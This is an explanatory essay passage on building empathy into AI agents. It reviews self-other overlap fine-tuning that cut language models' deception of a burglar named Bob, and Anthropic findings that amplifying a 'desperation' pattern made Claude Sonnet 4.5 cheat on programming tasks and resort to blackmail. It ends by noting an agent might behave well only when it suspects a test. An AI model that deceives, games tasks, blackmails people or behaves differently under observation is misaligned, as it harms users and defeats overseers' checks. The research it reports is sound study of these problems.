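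The method gets the other agent's wishes right when the two have conflicting interests, since both want the same thing, but it can't represent the disagreement when they have opposed ends. For example, a paperclip maximizer that imagined itself in a hospital bed would conclude that the patient needed paperclips. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) raise a more practical objection in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, that the method relies on mechanisms someone has to code by hand.

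### Training a model to represent self and other alike

Carauleanu and colleagues instead tried to create the overlap directly, hoping to make AI systems more honest. They were inspired by findings that people who have performed extreme acts of altruism have more similar brain activity in response to their own distress and other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap when others are in pain. These are correlations, so they don't establish that increasing the overlap would make anyone kinder.

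The method, *self-other overlap fine-tuning*, gives a finished language model some extra training.

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whom they are about. In one, the model is planning to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob is planning to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob.
2. They run the model on both prompts and record the numbers that one of its inner layers produces. Call these lists of numbers A(self) and A(other).
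3. They calculate the loss, which is the average squared difference between the two lists:

   loss = mean of (A(self) − A(other))².

4. They adjust the model slightly to make the loss smaller, and repeat.

To test the loss's effect on honesty, the researchers told each model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob. Only the model knew which of two rooms contained an expensive object and which contained a cheap one. Both wanted to steal the expensive object, and Bob asked which room to go to. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the cheap one. They tested each model on 250 versions of the story after each of five training runs. The loss contains no term for honesty or for Bob's welfare.

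| Model | Deceptive answers before training | With a request to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The drop is large, and asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The starting rate for the smallest model is less certain because the NeurIPS version of the paper reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%. On a general conversation test, the smallest model did as well as before and the other two did slightly worse.

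The training sometimes reduced deception in stories the models hadn't practised on. In one about a treasure hunt, the two larger models completely stopped deceiving Bob, while Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time. In another, about finding a key to escape from a room, Mistral's deception rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%.

In another experiment, agents moved around a simple two-dimensional world, and one earned a reward for luring its partner towards a false target. After overlap training, that agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though deception was still rewarded. The researchers added a second term to the loss to keep the agent's movements close to those before overlap training, so that it would not lose its other abilities.

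This approach has the advantage of changing how a model processes a situation, instead of rewarding it for what it says. As Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design*, a learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. It is unclear how long the change would last. In the game, Carauleanu and colleagues continued the overlap training alongside ordinary training, so the result doesn't show whether honesty would last after the overlap training stopped. Byrnes's argument about tofu suggests that further training on rewards could separate the model's representations of self and other again.

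### What the burglar test leaves out

These experiments measured deception, not cooperation. A model that tells Bob the truth loses the object and gets nothing back, so it is in the same position as Tanya when she cooperates with a defector. Honesty can still support cooperation, because people need accurate information to find trades like the one between the recruiter and the job candidate, but those two could have been honest and still failed to agree.

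The test also depends on Bob and the model wanting the same object. The model would send itself to the room with the expensive object, which is also the honest answer for Bob. If Bob instead wanted the cheap object, say a framed photograph of his mother, a model that treated his question exactly like its own would send him to the wrong room. Bob always wants the same object as the model in the burglar story and the variations that Carauleanu and colleagues used to test their method. As with most of the experiments on people, the evidence covers only conflicting interests, not differing values.

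Critics of the method ask what would happen if the overlap went too far. An assistant asked for a sandwich might, for example, make one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tested for this kind of confusion with a story in which Bob and the model had seen the same object in different places, and asked where Bob thought it was. After training, the two smaller models were still always right, and the largest was right 95.2% of the time. So a moderate amount of overlap left the models able to distinguish what Bob believed from what they had seen. The story did not test whether they could distinguish what each side wants, which is a separate ability.

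For future work, Carauleanu and colleagues suggest increasing the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and the user's, though they recognise that this would need careful balancing. One reason is that the loss uses the squared difference between the two representations, so it falls equally whichever one changes. The model could take on the user's preferences, or it could attribute its own to the user, as Bill did with the caps. With complete overlap, the model could not represent that Rose wants blue while it wants red, so it could not find the swap.

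### Emotions in language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they may already have something that works like emotion. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models, has internal patterns corresponding to particular emotions. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks and, in a fictional scenario, to resort to blackmail. Strengthening the pattern for calm made it less likely to do so. The paper calls these patterns "functional emotions" and does not claim that the model feels anything.

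These results support one part of the case for artificial empathy by showing that an emotion-like state can change what a model does. But in affective empathy, another's state must cause the emotion-like state, and the change in behaviour must also be helpful. A model that came to share its partner's desperation might become less trustworthy, much as personal distress can make people less helpful.

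Experiments with games give little reason to think that emotional language reliably promotes cooperation. Mikhail Mozikov and colleagues (2024) prompted several language models with emotions in bargaining and repeated games. The effects varied from model to model and often differed from human reactions, and positive emotions sometimes reduced cooperation. The prompts were more like putting a player in a mood than making the player care about somebody.

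Asking for a prediction worked better in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025). In one game, as in the choice between Bach and Mozart, the players preferred different options but both wanted to choose the same one. OpenAI's GPT-4 coordinated poorly at first and improved when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing. Like the perspective-taking recruiters, the players had to find an arrangement that suited both, and neither had an incentive to cheat. GPT-4 is an old model, so newer ones may coordinate well without being asked for a prediction.

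### Whether artificial empathy must be felt

Psychologists define affective empathy as involving feeling. The systems described here have at most its function, in that another agent's condition causes an internal state that changes what the system does. Nobody has a reliable test for whether the system also feels that state.

Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) that affective empathy matters because a machine that recognises emotions and displays concern, but has nothing at stake itself, resembles a sociopath. They recommend making artificial agents vulnerable so that harm matters to them. This is a good argument against relying on cognitive empathy alone, but a designer can give an agent something to lose without knowing whether it feels the loss. Yoshida and Man's agents could run out of energy, and the shared drive led them to feed each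 other whether or not they consciously felt hunger.

The calculation that leads agents to cooperate doesn't depend on feeling either. Albarracin and colleagues' agents cooperated because of a number the researchers set. If Tanya were a program with a concern weight of 0.5, she would cooperate with Cinque whatever she felt, even if she felt nothing.

Affective empathy could still matter through its effect on the partner. In nine studies published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues showed people supportive messages written by AI and told some participants that a person had written them. People found the same messages more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had sent them. Much of the benefit of empathy in negotiations may come from the goodwill it creates, as with the gas-station sellers, and an AI negotiator might create less of it. However, the difference in ratings came from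 people's beliefs about the sender, which a dishonest company could manipulate.

There are also reasons to prefer empathy without feeling. A system that felt the distress of everyone who used it might suffer on an enormous scale, and it would have a motive to stop paying attention to them. Byrnes considers giving an AI system human-like emotions, but in *Notes on technical alignment* he leans towards having programmers find the concepts of human emotions that the system has learned from watching people.

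Since a program's sympathetic words don't reveal its objective, partners who can't read its code would need other evidence. They could inspect its internal states or watch what it does when it could gain by cheating. For example, they could test whether it would send the parcel if it were in Bill's position and had to post its cap under a false name. But a capable program might send it only because it suspected a test.
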